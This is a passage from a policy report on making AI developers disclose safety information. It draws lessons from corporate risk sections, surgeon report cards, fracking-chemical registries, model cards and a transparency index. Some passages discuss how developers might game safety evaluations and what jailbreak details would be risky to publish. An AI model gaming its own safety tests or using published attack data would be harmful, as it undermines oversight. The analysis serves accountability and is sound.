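Specific wording also seems to have helped professional analysts. Morgan Stanley's analysts publish an optimistic, a central and a pessimistic forecast of each share's value. If they understand a company's risks, a wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values should be followed by a large surprise in the share price over the next year. Across 627 cases, this held for companies with the most specific fifth of risk sections but not for those with the least specific fifth.

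The result may not carry over to frontier developers, which spend heavily on research. Companies that spent more on research wrote less specific risk sections, presumably to avoid helping competitors. Hope and colleagues found a statistically significant market response only among companies that reported no research spending, although for share prices the difference between these companies and the rest could have been due to chance. None of these tests shows that a company reduced a risk because it had to describe it.

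### Why boilerplate grew

The SEC complained about vague risk sections. In 2010 the magazine *CFO* reported that an SEC reviewer had told Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, that its note about market conditions and pension assets was "too broad and generic". Companies responded by adding specific details, but Hope and colleagues found that the total word count grew faster. Risk sections in 2011 therefore contained more facts than those in 2006, but also more filler per fact.

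*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found the same trend across the whole annual report. From 1996 to 2013, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, boilerplate increased, and specificity fell. The researchers counted a sentence's words as boilerplate if it contained a phrase that recurs across many companies' reports. New accounting and SEC requirements explained most of the growth in length, and three topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all of it.

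Companies have a legal reason to keep the filler. American securities law gives some protection to forecasts that turn out wrong if "meaningful cautionary language" accompanied them. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that a compulsory risk section may count as such language. A long list of risks could therefore protect a company even if no investor reads it. But companies can also be sued for leaving out specifics. In 2015 investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair because its section on competition hadn't named a rival, Overstock.

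Experiments also suggest that companies would choose to be specific about some things and vague about others. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports that investors became more willing to invest when a company was specific about the causes of a risk, and less willing when it was specific about the consequences. In *Fruitless effort?* (Miao and colleagues, 2025), amateur investors judged a company more favourably if it described its risk management specifically than if it didn't mention risk management. A frontier developer with similar readers would benefit from explaining its safeguards at length and saying little about what an accident could do.

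Since the SEC changed the rule in 2020, companies may still list risks that could apply to any company, but must put them under a separate heading at the end, which makes them easier to skip. Companies must also add a summary if the risk section runs to more than fifteen pages.

### Comply or explain

British corporate governance combines a general duty with a specific default. A code sets out good practice, such as having different people serve as chair and chief executive. A listed company can depart from the code but has to explain why.

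*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code increased over that period, but companies that departed from it often gave uninformative standard explanations, and some gave none. Arcot and colleagues questioned whether shareholders were monitoring the explanations at all.

The two findings are compatible because outsiders can see whether a company has split the roles of chair and chief executive, and a company that hasn't must say so. The duty to explain made non-compliance visible and slightly awkward, even though the explanations were poor. However, there was no comparison group without the code, so some of the trend may reflect changing opinion among investors and directors. Compliance can also be superficial. In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from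 the code for good reasons performed better than the others, and that simply following the code didn't reliably lead to better performance.

SB 53's framework clause requires developers to explain their approach but sets no default practice. A clause closer to the British code would make testing by an outside laboratory the default before each model's release, and require a developer that skips the test to give its reasons. The developer could still write a useless explanation, but the public would know that no outside test had taken place.

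### Hiring algorithms in New York City

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, shows that specifying exactly what firms must publish is of little use if they can decide that the law doesn't apply to them. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool each year for race and sex bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. This requirement is operational in content, and the results are numbers. For example, if a tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 45/50, or 0.9.

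The law's weak point is its definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output outweighs every other criterion, overrides human conclusions or is the sole basis of the decision. An employer that says its recruiters decide for themselves can conclude it has nothing to publish, and outsiders cannot see how much weight the recruiters give the score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no report might not use a tool, might have decided its tool fell outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. They called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8,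 a common rule of thumb for acceptable results in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they didn't need to publish.

The city did little to find out which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department responsible for enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in roughly two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

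This evidence does not show whether employers made their tools fairer, stopped using them or just changed how they described recruiters' use of them. Developers have less room to avoid the state AI laws through such redescription, because those laws define a frontier developer by computing power and there are few such developers. But a developer is still the first to judge whether it has modified a model "substantially" enough to need a new transparency report.

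### Moderation decisions in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to tell users why it removed or restricted their posts. Platforms also send each statement of reasons to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. They fill in a form with fixed lists of options for items such as the type of content, the restriction, the legal or contractual ground, and the use of automation.

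The main problem was inconsistent data rather than failure to publish. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X. The form contributed to the problem because its categories didn't always suit what platforms needed to report.

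*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion. A platform can choose a broad category that fits almost any decision. The database doesn't include the post itself, so a reader usually can't check whether the category was right. Hundreds of millions of records can therefore give exact dates and counts without giving a specific reason for each decision, which is what users and researchers most want to know.

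Both studies cover the first months of the database, and neither measures whether it improved moderation. The Commission has since introduced more uniform categories, which should make platforms easier to compare but won't show whether a post was classified correctly. An AI incident form built from drop-down menus would have the same weakness unless officials could also see the evidence behind each entry.

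### When a general duty has changed conduct

| Regime | Failure to publish | Empty or unusable publication | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| California supply chains | 18 of 105 large retailers in January 2012 | 50 of the other 87 gave no extensive detail | Suppliers improved by 15%, according to Guoman She |
| UK Modern Slavery Act | About 40% of eligible companies | Common | Not measured by the reviews |
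| US risk factors | Not the main problem | Words grew faster than specific details | Not measured |
| UK governance code | Some departures unexplained | Standard explanations common | Compliance rose, without a comparison group |
| New York hiring tools | 373 of 391 employers had no visible audit, but some were exempt | Few audits to judge | Not measured |
| EU moderation database | Not the main problem | Inconsistent records and broad categories | Not measured |

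California's retailers wrote thin statements under the Act, but the companies in Guoman She's study still seem to have improved their suppliers' conduct. A reader who judged the Act only by its statements would have called it a failure. A law that produces long, detailed statements might also not change conduct at all.

The 15% estimate is also not obviously smaller than the effects of laws that require measured results, although the figures aren't comparable. The 15% refers to an index of human rights performance, while the other figures refer to things like water violations or tons of carbon dioxide. But the estimate does show that a categorical requirement can have an effect.

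The general duties that seem to have worked were helped by someone asking for more specific information than the law required. KnowTheChain turned five broad topics into a score out of 100. The governance code specified exactly what British companies had to explain. American securities reviewers also asked for specifics, but with less success, because a company could satisfy them by adding a few details to text that kept getting longer. Shoppers had no specific questions to guide them, and in Chilton and Sarfaty's experiments they could barely tell a strong statement from a weak one.

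Some of these conditions are easier to meet in frontier AI. One person can read the frameworks of a dozen developers, whereas a campaign group would need a large staff to read statements from 2,600 manufacturers and retailers. Large business customers could also refuse to buy unless a developer answers their own questions, such as when a safeguard was last tested and what the result was.

Checking whether the answers are true is harder. Journalists and labour inspectors can visit a supplier's factory, and companies can send their own auditors. Outside researchers can test a released AI model, but they normally can't examine one that a developer uses only internally, or see which tests the developer decided not to run. A developer under pressure could also replace an outside assessor with its own staff, much as some companies in Yu's study brought work in-house, and its framework would still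 cover the topic of assessment.

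## What detailed disclosure costs

A duty to disclose exact facts can distort a company's priorities, reveal its trade secrets and help people attack its systems. Some of these harms arise whenever anyone with power over the company sees the facts, even if it is only a regulator. Others arise only if the company has to publish the facts, so a law can avoid them by letting the company send some facts only to a regulator.

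### Effort moves to what is measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They might also cheat, as one teacher in South Carolina did by giving students the answers.

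In the main version of their model, the worker's costs depend only on total attention across all tasks, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. In some cases the employer does best to pay the same wage regardless of performance.

A developer that has to publish how often jailbreaks succeed has a reason to lower that figure, and less reason to look for dangers that nobody has a test for. Suppose a safety team spends five months on the jailbreak test and five on unknown dangers, and each kind of work is useless without the other, so the team's output is 5 × 5 = 25. Once the result has to be public, the company increases the work to twelve months but spends eleven of them on the test. The output falls to 11 × 1 = 11. If the two kinds of work added instead of multiplying,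 the output would have risen from 10 to 12.

This is a serious argument for categorical requirements, which resemble a fixed wage because they don't reward any particular result. But a fixed wage works only if the worker does a reasonable amount of every task anyway, and competition gives developers reasons to cut safety work that nobody sees. Another remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An outside laboratory could run the standard tests while a team at the developer looked for dangers that the tests miss.

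Confidentiality doesn't solve this problem. A regulator that judged developers by one test score would distort their priorities just as the public would.

### Heart surgeons and sicker patients

The best-known evidence comes from coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for the operation in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see risk factors that the formula omits. If the formula gives a patient a 4% risk of death and the surgeon thinks it is 12%, the surgeon can expect a better published rate by refusing to operate.

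*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two more reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients. A mediocre surgeon does almost as well as a good one on healthy patients, so treating mostly healthy people makes the two hard to tell apart. Sick patients' results also vary more, and a few unlucky deaths can hurt a surgeon's reputation more than a few lucky survivals help it.

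Earlier studies had found large improvements in New York, but most covered only patients who had the operation, so they couldn't detect harm to those whom surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues instead followed elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had surgery. Hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

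After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states were about 4–5% less ill than they would otherwise have been, measured by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart-attack patients as a whole showed no such change. Surgeons did more bypass operations, but all the extra ones were on healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about half a point, from 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not rise significantly in the other. Average hospital spending increased by about 4%.

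The report cards also seem to have had a benefit, because more of the sickest heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

### Later disputes about the report cards

That conclusion depends partly on the choice of comparison states. When Dranove and colleagues used only three nearby states, the shift to healthier patients and the harm to sicker ones remained, but the rise in spending became smaller and statistically insignificant. The data also end in 1994, so they can't show whether hospitals improved later.

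Later research on public reporting in medicine is more favourable. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review of 27 studies, found mainly positive effects. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019) caution in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* that the studies differ too much for a confident conclusion. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) report in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* modest improvements in some outcomes, but also avoidance of high-risk cases and less willingness to try new techniques. Results can improve among treated patients while worsening among those whom doctors refuse, so studies that count both groups deserve more weight.

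Doctors report avoiding risky patients. In a survey described in BIDMC's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018), 65% of respondents said that public reporting had led them at least twice to avoid a medically justified PCI, a procedure that opens a blocked artery without open surgery. Doctors who disliked the system may have been more likely to respond.

New York responded by excluding patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly can't pump enough blood, from its published PCI death rates starting in 2006. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* found that the share of these patients who received PCI then rose from 31% to 41%, although the share was higher in Michigan, the comparison state. According to *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions*, deaths in hospital also fell relative to other states. But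 the published rates no longer cover some of the patients for whom a doctor's skill may matter most.

AI developers could likewise choose easier tests or less skilled attackers, or abandon a test that was going badly. The method Dranove and colleagues used suggests a remedy, which is to count everyone at risk instead of only the patients the provider chose to treat. Pennsylvania later published results for heart-attack patients too. An AI law could require results for every model above the computing threshold and every test the developer started, including those it didn't finish.

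Disclosure may lead to selection only when it is public. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) summarises research in which report cards led providers to select patients only when the cards were public. But quality also improved only when the cards were public, so keeping them secret would have removed the benefit along with the harm. A regulator that can block an AI model's release might produce both effects even if nothing is published.

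### Trade secrets in fracking fluid

Companies often object that exact disclosure gives away their secrets. State laws on fracking chemicals are a useful test of this objection. Fracking companies usually report their chemicals to a public registry, FracFocus, and most states let them withhold trade secrets.

Companies have used this exemption heavily. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) found that companies withheld at least one ingredient on 85% of the forms in the registry's 2016 version. Across all the forms studied, companies identified 82% of the listed chemicals, but a withheld ingredient can be the toxic one, and one entry can hide several chemicals. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of forms with a trade-secret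 claim rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022.

FracFocus tried to reduce withholding with a new format. FracFocus's *Trade Secrets* explains that this "systems approach" separates the list of chemicals from the list of branded products, so a rival can see what went into the well but can't easily tell which product contained it. Trellis's *Baker Hughes clues reveals formerly secret frack chemicals* reports that the service company Halliburton objected that some risk remained. Soon after the new format became the default, 76% of the forms that used it withheld something, compared with 93% of traditional forms. By the end of 2018, the figures were 88% for the new format and 85% for the traditional one. Better protection for secrets did not lead to a lasting increase in disclosure while companies could still claim an exemption.

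Narrower exemptions worked better. California requires companies to give the state every ingredient even if they claim a trade secret, and Trickey and colleagues found nothing withheld in the 370 Californian forms they examined. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 22-1348* (2022) ended secrecy for the identity of chemicals but kept them separate from product names. It also put duties on chemical manufacturers, because well operators often didn't know what was in the products they bought.

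Companies were slow to comply with the Colorado law. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret In Colorado* (2025) found disclosures for only 439 of 1,114 wells (39%) by May 2025. After that report and more than a dozen warning letters from the regulator, compliance reached about 97% by September, according to Capital & Main's *Oil and Gas Companies Used Banned Toxic Chemicals Near the Rocky Mountains*. At one site, the state's database listed 30 chemicals that were missing from FracFocus. The state also notified ten companies that they appeared to have used banned chemicals, though four replied that they had listed the chemicals by mistake.

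### Whether rivals learned from the data

The companies' worry about rivals was justified. In a draft paper, *Learning by Viewing?*, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) studied 4,862 wells in Pennsylvania. From February 2011 companies had to report their chemicals to the state, but competitors had little access to the reports. In April 2012 the state made companies publish the information on FracFocus. The researchers obtained the earlier reports, which let them compare recipes that rivals could see with recipes they couldn't.

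Companies' recipes became more alike once rivals could see them. Wells produced more gas if their recipes resembled the visible recipes of highly productive companies, but resembling recipes that were still hidden made no detectable difference. For an otherwise average well owned by one company, Hunt, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of similarity raised predicted output by 29%.

Copying also seems to have discouraged invention. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that the share of wells with experimental recipes at the most productive companies fell from 15% to 5.7%. Fetter and colleagues did not calculate whether society gained or lost overall. Covert and Sweeney's *Secrecy Rules and Exploratory Investment* describes the same trade-off in theory, with secrecy reducing free-riding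 but also reducing how much companies learn from one another.

For AI, the trade-secret objection is stronger when a competitor could use the disclosed information. A training method is like a fracking recipe in this respect. A model's failure rate is more like a well's gas output, which companies in Pennsylvania already had to report. A full description of a safeguard falls in between. Rivals that copied the safeguard might make their own models safer, which would benefit the public, but the company that invented it might then spend less on developing new safeguards.

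This objection applies almost entirely to publication. Rivals didn't benefit from the recipes when only the Pennsylvania regulator could easily see them. Fetter and colleagues note that a competent regulator could achieve many of the benefits of disclosure without telling the public.

### Facts that could help an attacker

Some facts about AI safeguards would be dangerous to publish, including the exact inputs that got past a filter, the subjects the filter misses, the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge, and unpatched vulnerabilities in the systems that store model weights. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because developers could train their models on them.

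Most of the facts that readers need to check a disclosure are much safer to publish. An attacker gains little from the date of a test, the name of the laboratory, the number of attempts or the name of the executive who approved the release. Technical detail can also be harmless. For example, Amazon's framework names its encryption standards, and good encryption remains secure when an attacker knows the method, as long as the key is secret.

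Whether to publish a failure rate is harder to decide. The safeguards of the hypothetical Model M failed in 23 of 1,000 attempts before the company's repair and in 6 of 1,000 after it. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 90% chance of at least one success before the repair and a 45% chance after it. Attackers can use published rates to estimate how persistent they need to be and to choose which company's model to try first. However, they can also learn this by testing the models themselves, which most customers and officials can't do.

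Delaying public disclosure solves much of this problem. Security researchers who find a fault in software often tell its maker privately and publish the details after it is fixed. An AI developer could likewise tell a regulator about a weakness at once and the public after fixing it. The delay needs a deadline, or a developer could keep a weakness secret by never fixing it. Delay helps less if people have already downloaded the model's weights, because the developer can't fix their copies.

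Redaction is useful if the developer gives a specific reason for it. From "We have left out the 23 successful inputs because they still work on an older model", readers learn what is missing and when the reason might expire, which they can't learn from "Removed for security reasons". The state laws' redaction clauses don't require this much precision.

Confidential reports carry some security risk too, because a government database of every developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target. Officials could inspect the most sensitive records at the company instead of keeping copies.

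### Too much to read

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure usually fails because people don't read, understand or use what they receive. A disclosure can be too long to absorb, or people can receive too many, even if each is short. Lawmakers make this worse by responding to each failure with another disclosure requirement.

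Their main concern is ordinary people who face unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or consenting to medical treatment. The objection is weaker for reports from a dozen AI developers, which specialists can read. It still applies to customers and most journalists, and the experiments on complex disclosure suggest that even attentive readers miss bad news in long documents. The remedy is a short public summary that gives the same few figures in the same order for every model, with the full report also available. A summary in the developer's own words could easily become boilerplate.

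Officials can also receive more information than they can process. Pennsylvania's regulator had too few staff to process the fracking reports it received, and some took 18 months or longer to appear in its system. Many of the reports were scans with handwritten corrections, and Fetter and colleagues spent about 1,800 hours typing their data into a usable form. Developers should therefore report their figures in machine-readable form, and the regulator needs enough staff to examine them.

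The direct cost to large developers is probably modest. If a company with $500 million in revenue hired ten people at $400,000 each to prepare its disclosures, it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8% of its revenue. The share would be much lower for the largest developers and higher for smaller companies, which is a good reason to give smaller companies lighter duties. Testing is likely to be the expensive part, but a developer that already runs the tests can report the results cheaply. Safety engineers' time may be scarcer than money, and they would have to stop other work to write or check the reports.

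### Tests that are not ready for the statute book

A law that requires companies to disclose exact results could make them rely on a bad test. Medicine has this problem even though death is easy to define. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* explains that if a formula underestimates the danger of difficult cases, a cardiologist who accepts them may wrongly appear incompetent. EuroSCORE II, an established formula, performed poorly for emergency heart surgery. Tests of dangerous AI abilities are newer, and a test can become useless within months if every new model gets nearly full marks.

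This objection applies to exact requirements even when the results are confidential, but only if the law specifies the test. A law can instead require each developer to state which test it used, why it used that test, and the result. Readers can then check the claim, though they may not be able to compare developers.

If comparison is important, an agency such as New York's office for frontier AI can choose the tests and replace them as they age. The state's experience with heart patients shows that an agency can correct a measure but may be slow to do so. New York began publishing death rates for PCI in 1992, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016), but didn't exclude patients in shock until 2006. In 2010 it also began to exclude some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest, according to *Management of Patients With Cardiac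 Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017). An AI agency couldn't wait 14 years to make a correction, so its list of tests could expire every year unless the agency renewed it.

### Testing less and writing less down

A developer that must publish every test result may avoid tests that could produce damaging ones. Suppose a test would save a developer $3 million by finding faults early, but has a 10% chance of producing a result that would cost it $50 million in lost business if published. The expected loss is $5 million, so the developer skips the test. If only a regulator saw the result, and a bad one cost $20 million in delays and repairs, the expected loss would be $2 million and the developer would run the test.

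Staff may also stop recording doubts if outsiders will read them. Surgeons have long met privately to discuss complications, and Leivaditis and colleagues describe these meetings as a way to learn from mistakes without assigning blame. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites a questionnaire in which 90% of cardiothoracic surgeons thought hospitals should collect data on individual surgeons but not publish it.

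But private discussion can protect bad practice. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, concerns about the deaths of children after heart surgery went unaddressed for years. A public inquiry later recommended publishing results for individual consultants.

A law can protect early discussion without letting developers avoid unfavorable findings. It could require developers to run certain tests, state which ones they didn't run, and keep the records. Working notes could stay confidential while final results became public. A developer could still word its notes carefully, but it couldn't skip a required test without admitting it or making a false statement.

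### Full detail for regulators, summaries for the public

The replies can be combined into a system of tiered disclosure, in which the regulator can see everything relevant and the public receives whatever is safe to publish. The table shows one way to divide the information.

| Fact | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Test, date, tester and number of attempts | Before release | At release |
| Failure rate and the developer's limit | Before release | At release, or after a short delay for repairs |
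| Unrepaired weakness | Immediately | After repair, or on a fixed date |
| Successful attack inputs and test questions | Inspection on request | Not published |
| Protection of model weights | Inspection at the company | Standard met and who checked it |
| Methods that rivals could copy | When relevant to a risk | General description |
| Reasons for release | In full | Summary, with redactions explained |

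Tiered disclosure largely resolves the objections about trade secrets and attackers. It only partly resolves the concern that developers will test less, because a developer may fear the regulator as well as the public. It doesn't address distorted effort or poor tests, which need better measures.

Too much confidentiality also has drawbacks. The surgery research found improvement only when report cards were public, and Tomar's study of greenhouse-gas reporting suggested something similar. A regulator with strong powers could make up for some of the lost public pressure, so the case for publishing results is stronger in the American states than in the European Union, where the Commission can restrict a model.

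## Model cards and system cards

The state laws let developers decide how much detail to give about a model's tests, and developers usually put this detail in the model card or system card. These cards are therefore the most direct evidence of what companies report when a law requires summaries.

### From two pages to 319

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model. The proposal responded to problems in systems such as face recognition, which companies had put into use before researchers discovered that it made more errors on darker-skinned women. The template has nine sections, including ones on intended use, training data and test results for different groups of people. One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

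The template combines categorical and operational requirements. A developer can define the intended use as broadly as it likes, but it should also report measured results for each group, which someone with the same photographs could check. The template wasn't designed for dangerous abilities. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that it has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. It also has no instruction to link each tested ability to a particular benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and way of prompting the model.

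Frontier developers now report such tests at great length. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer regularly works through these cards but skipped parts of this one. The card still leaves out some basic facts. *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, although the original template asked for the model's type and its training data.

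Under SB 53, a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in a system card or model card, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The card must then be public by the time the developer releases the model, and the law's ban on misleading statements applies to it. Either a three-page card or a 319-page one could comply if it contained the required summaries.

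### What 32,111 model cards contained

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In October 2022, only about 43% of the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Based on a keyword search, about 74% of the cards had a section on the model's training, but only 17.4% had one on its limitations and 15.4% had one on its evaluation.

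In their analysis of topics, Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Only 2% of cards covered environmental impact, and about 85% of those sections seem to be boilerplate written by an automated tool.

The researchers also tested whether better cards affect users by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation and comparing their downloads with those of 92 similar models. For the 16 models in the second batch, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. For the 26 in the first batch, downloads rose by about 2% in both the documented and comparison groups, perhaps because American Thanksgiving fell in the weeks after the change. The effect is therefore uncertain, and even if better cards do increase downloads, that would not show that users choose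 safer models, since they may simply like documented ones.

Most of these cards were not for frontier models, and all of them predate the current laws. They mainly show why documentation should not be judged by its headings.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of disclosure by large developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30, the model itself, including its risks; and 36, how people use it.

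Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers collected public information on the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering the researchers.

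The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group with scores from 26 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little incentive to earn a very good one.

The differences are clearer on the topics that matter most for catastrophic risk. The table shows how many indicators IBM and six larger or better-known developers satisfied.

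| Company | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards built into the model (of 5) | Computing power (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1 |

IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but IBM may have had less to lose from disclosure. It estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. That is almost certainly far too little to reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model.

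The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. These averages are not directly comparable because the editions measured different things. In 2024 the researchers began to ask companies for reports, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025 the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made many of the others stricter. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

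Some of the decline came from developers no longer disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The averages don't show how much of the 17-point drop came from such withdrawals.

The index seems to get companies to publish more. An earlier review found that by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protected model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they protect weights, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, and neither count measures whether security improved.

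### Why a higher score may not mean a more checkable card

The index gives one point for each indicator, whether it concerns a general topic or a fact that outsiders can test. Companies do much better on the general topics. Nine of the 13 companies listed the risks they had considered, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM also published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Similarly, eight companies listed their safeguards, three reported how well those safeguards worked, and none published enough for others to reproduce the results.

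A developer with a score of 35 could raise it to 40 by publishing its product roadmap, an organisation chart, its cloud provider's name, a whistleblower policy and a summary of user feedback, without telling readers anything new about whether its model can help make a weapon. If a second developer added the number of questions, the margin of error and the experts' score to its report on a biological weapons test, its score might not change, because it already had the point for publishing risk results.

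Wan and colleagues also sometimes give points when a developer doesn't have the information but names the company that does, such as a cloud provider that knows the energy use. This is fair to the developer, but the reader still doesn't get the information.

The researchers have tried to correct this weakness. Under the old indicators, a company could get a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. More operational questions are likely to lower scores at first, so the 2025 average is not good evidence that cards became less useful.

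### What a card should report about one test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a standard for how developers should report benchmark tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria, and a card can get full, half or no credit for each. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. To prevent superficial compliance, they avoided vague categorical questions, such as whether a card describes how the test was developed, and instead asked operational ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key.

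The table shows what the standard would mean for an invented test. Several of the operational entries follow McCaslin and colleagues' own examples.

| Element | Categorical entry | Operational entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Biological misuse | Novices with at most a science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen |
| Questions | A virology benchmark | All 48 questions in a laboratory troubleshooting test, with one printed as a sample |
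| Prompting | Standard methods | Release version with safety filters off, no web access, one attempt per question, exact prompt supplied |
| Human baseline | Compared with people | Science undergraduates scored 60% |
| Dangerous score | Considered case by case | Below 60% is strong evidence against the ability; 60% or more requires further tests; limit set before the test |
| Result | No serious concern | 34 of 48 correct (71%), so further tests are required |

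The operational entries let readers disagree with the developer. They can argue that undergraduates are the wrong comparison, or that answering questions is much easier than laboratory work. They can also calculate how precise the result is. If the 48 questions are a fair sample of the subject, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 48) ≈ 0.13

The model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. A score of 55% would be below the limit, but it would have a similar margin of error and so would be weak grounds for ruling out the danger. A reader who knew only that the developer had used a virology benchmark couldn't make this objection.

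A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers' prompts failed to bring it out. Safety filters can also make a model look less capable than it would be after a jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model in two forms, with extra safeguards on Fable, so a result for "the model" would be ambiguous unless the card identified which form the testers used.

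McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold hazardous details if an independent body sees them and confirms the relevant facts in the card. They also accept sample questions with the pathogen's name blacked out. Their standard grades only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a poor test that it reports completely.

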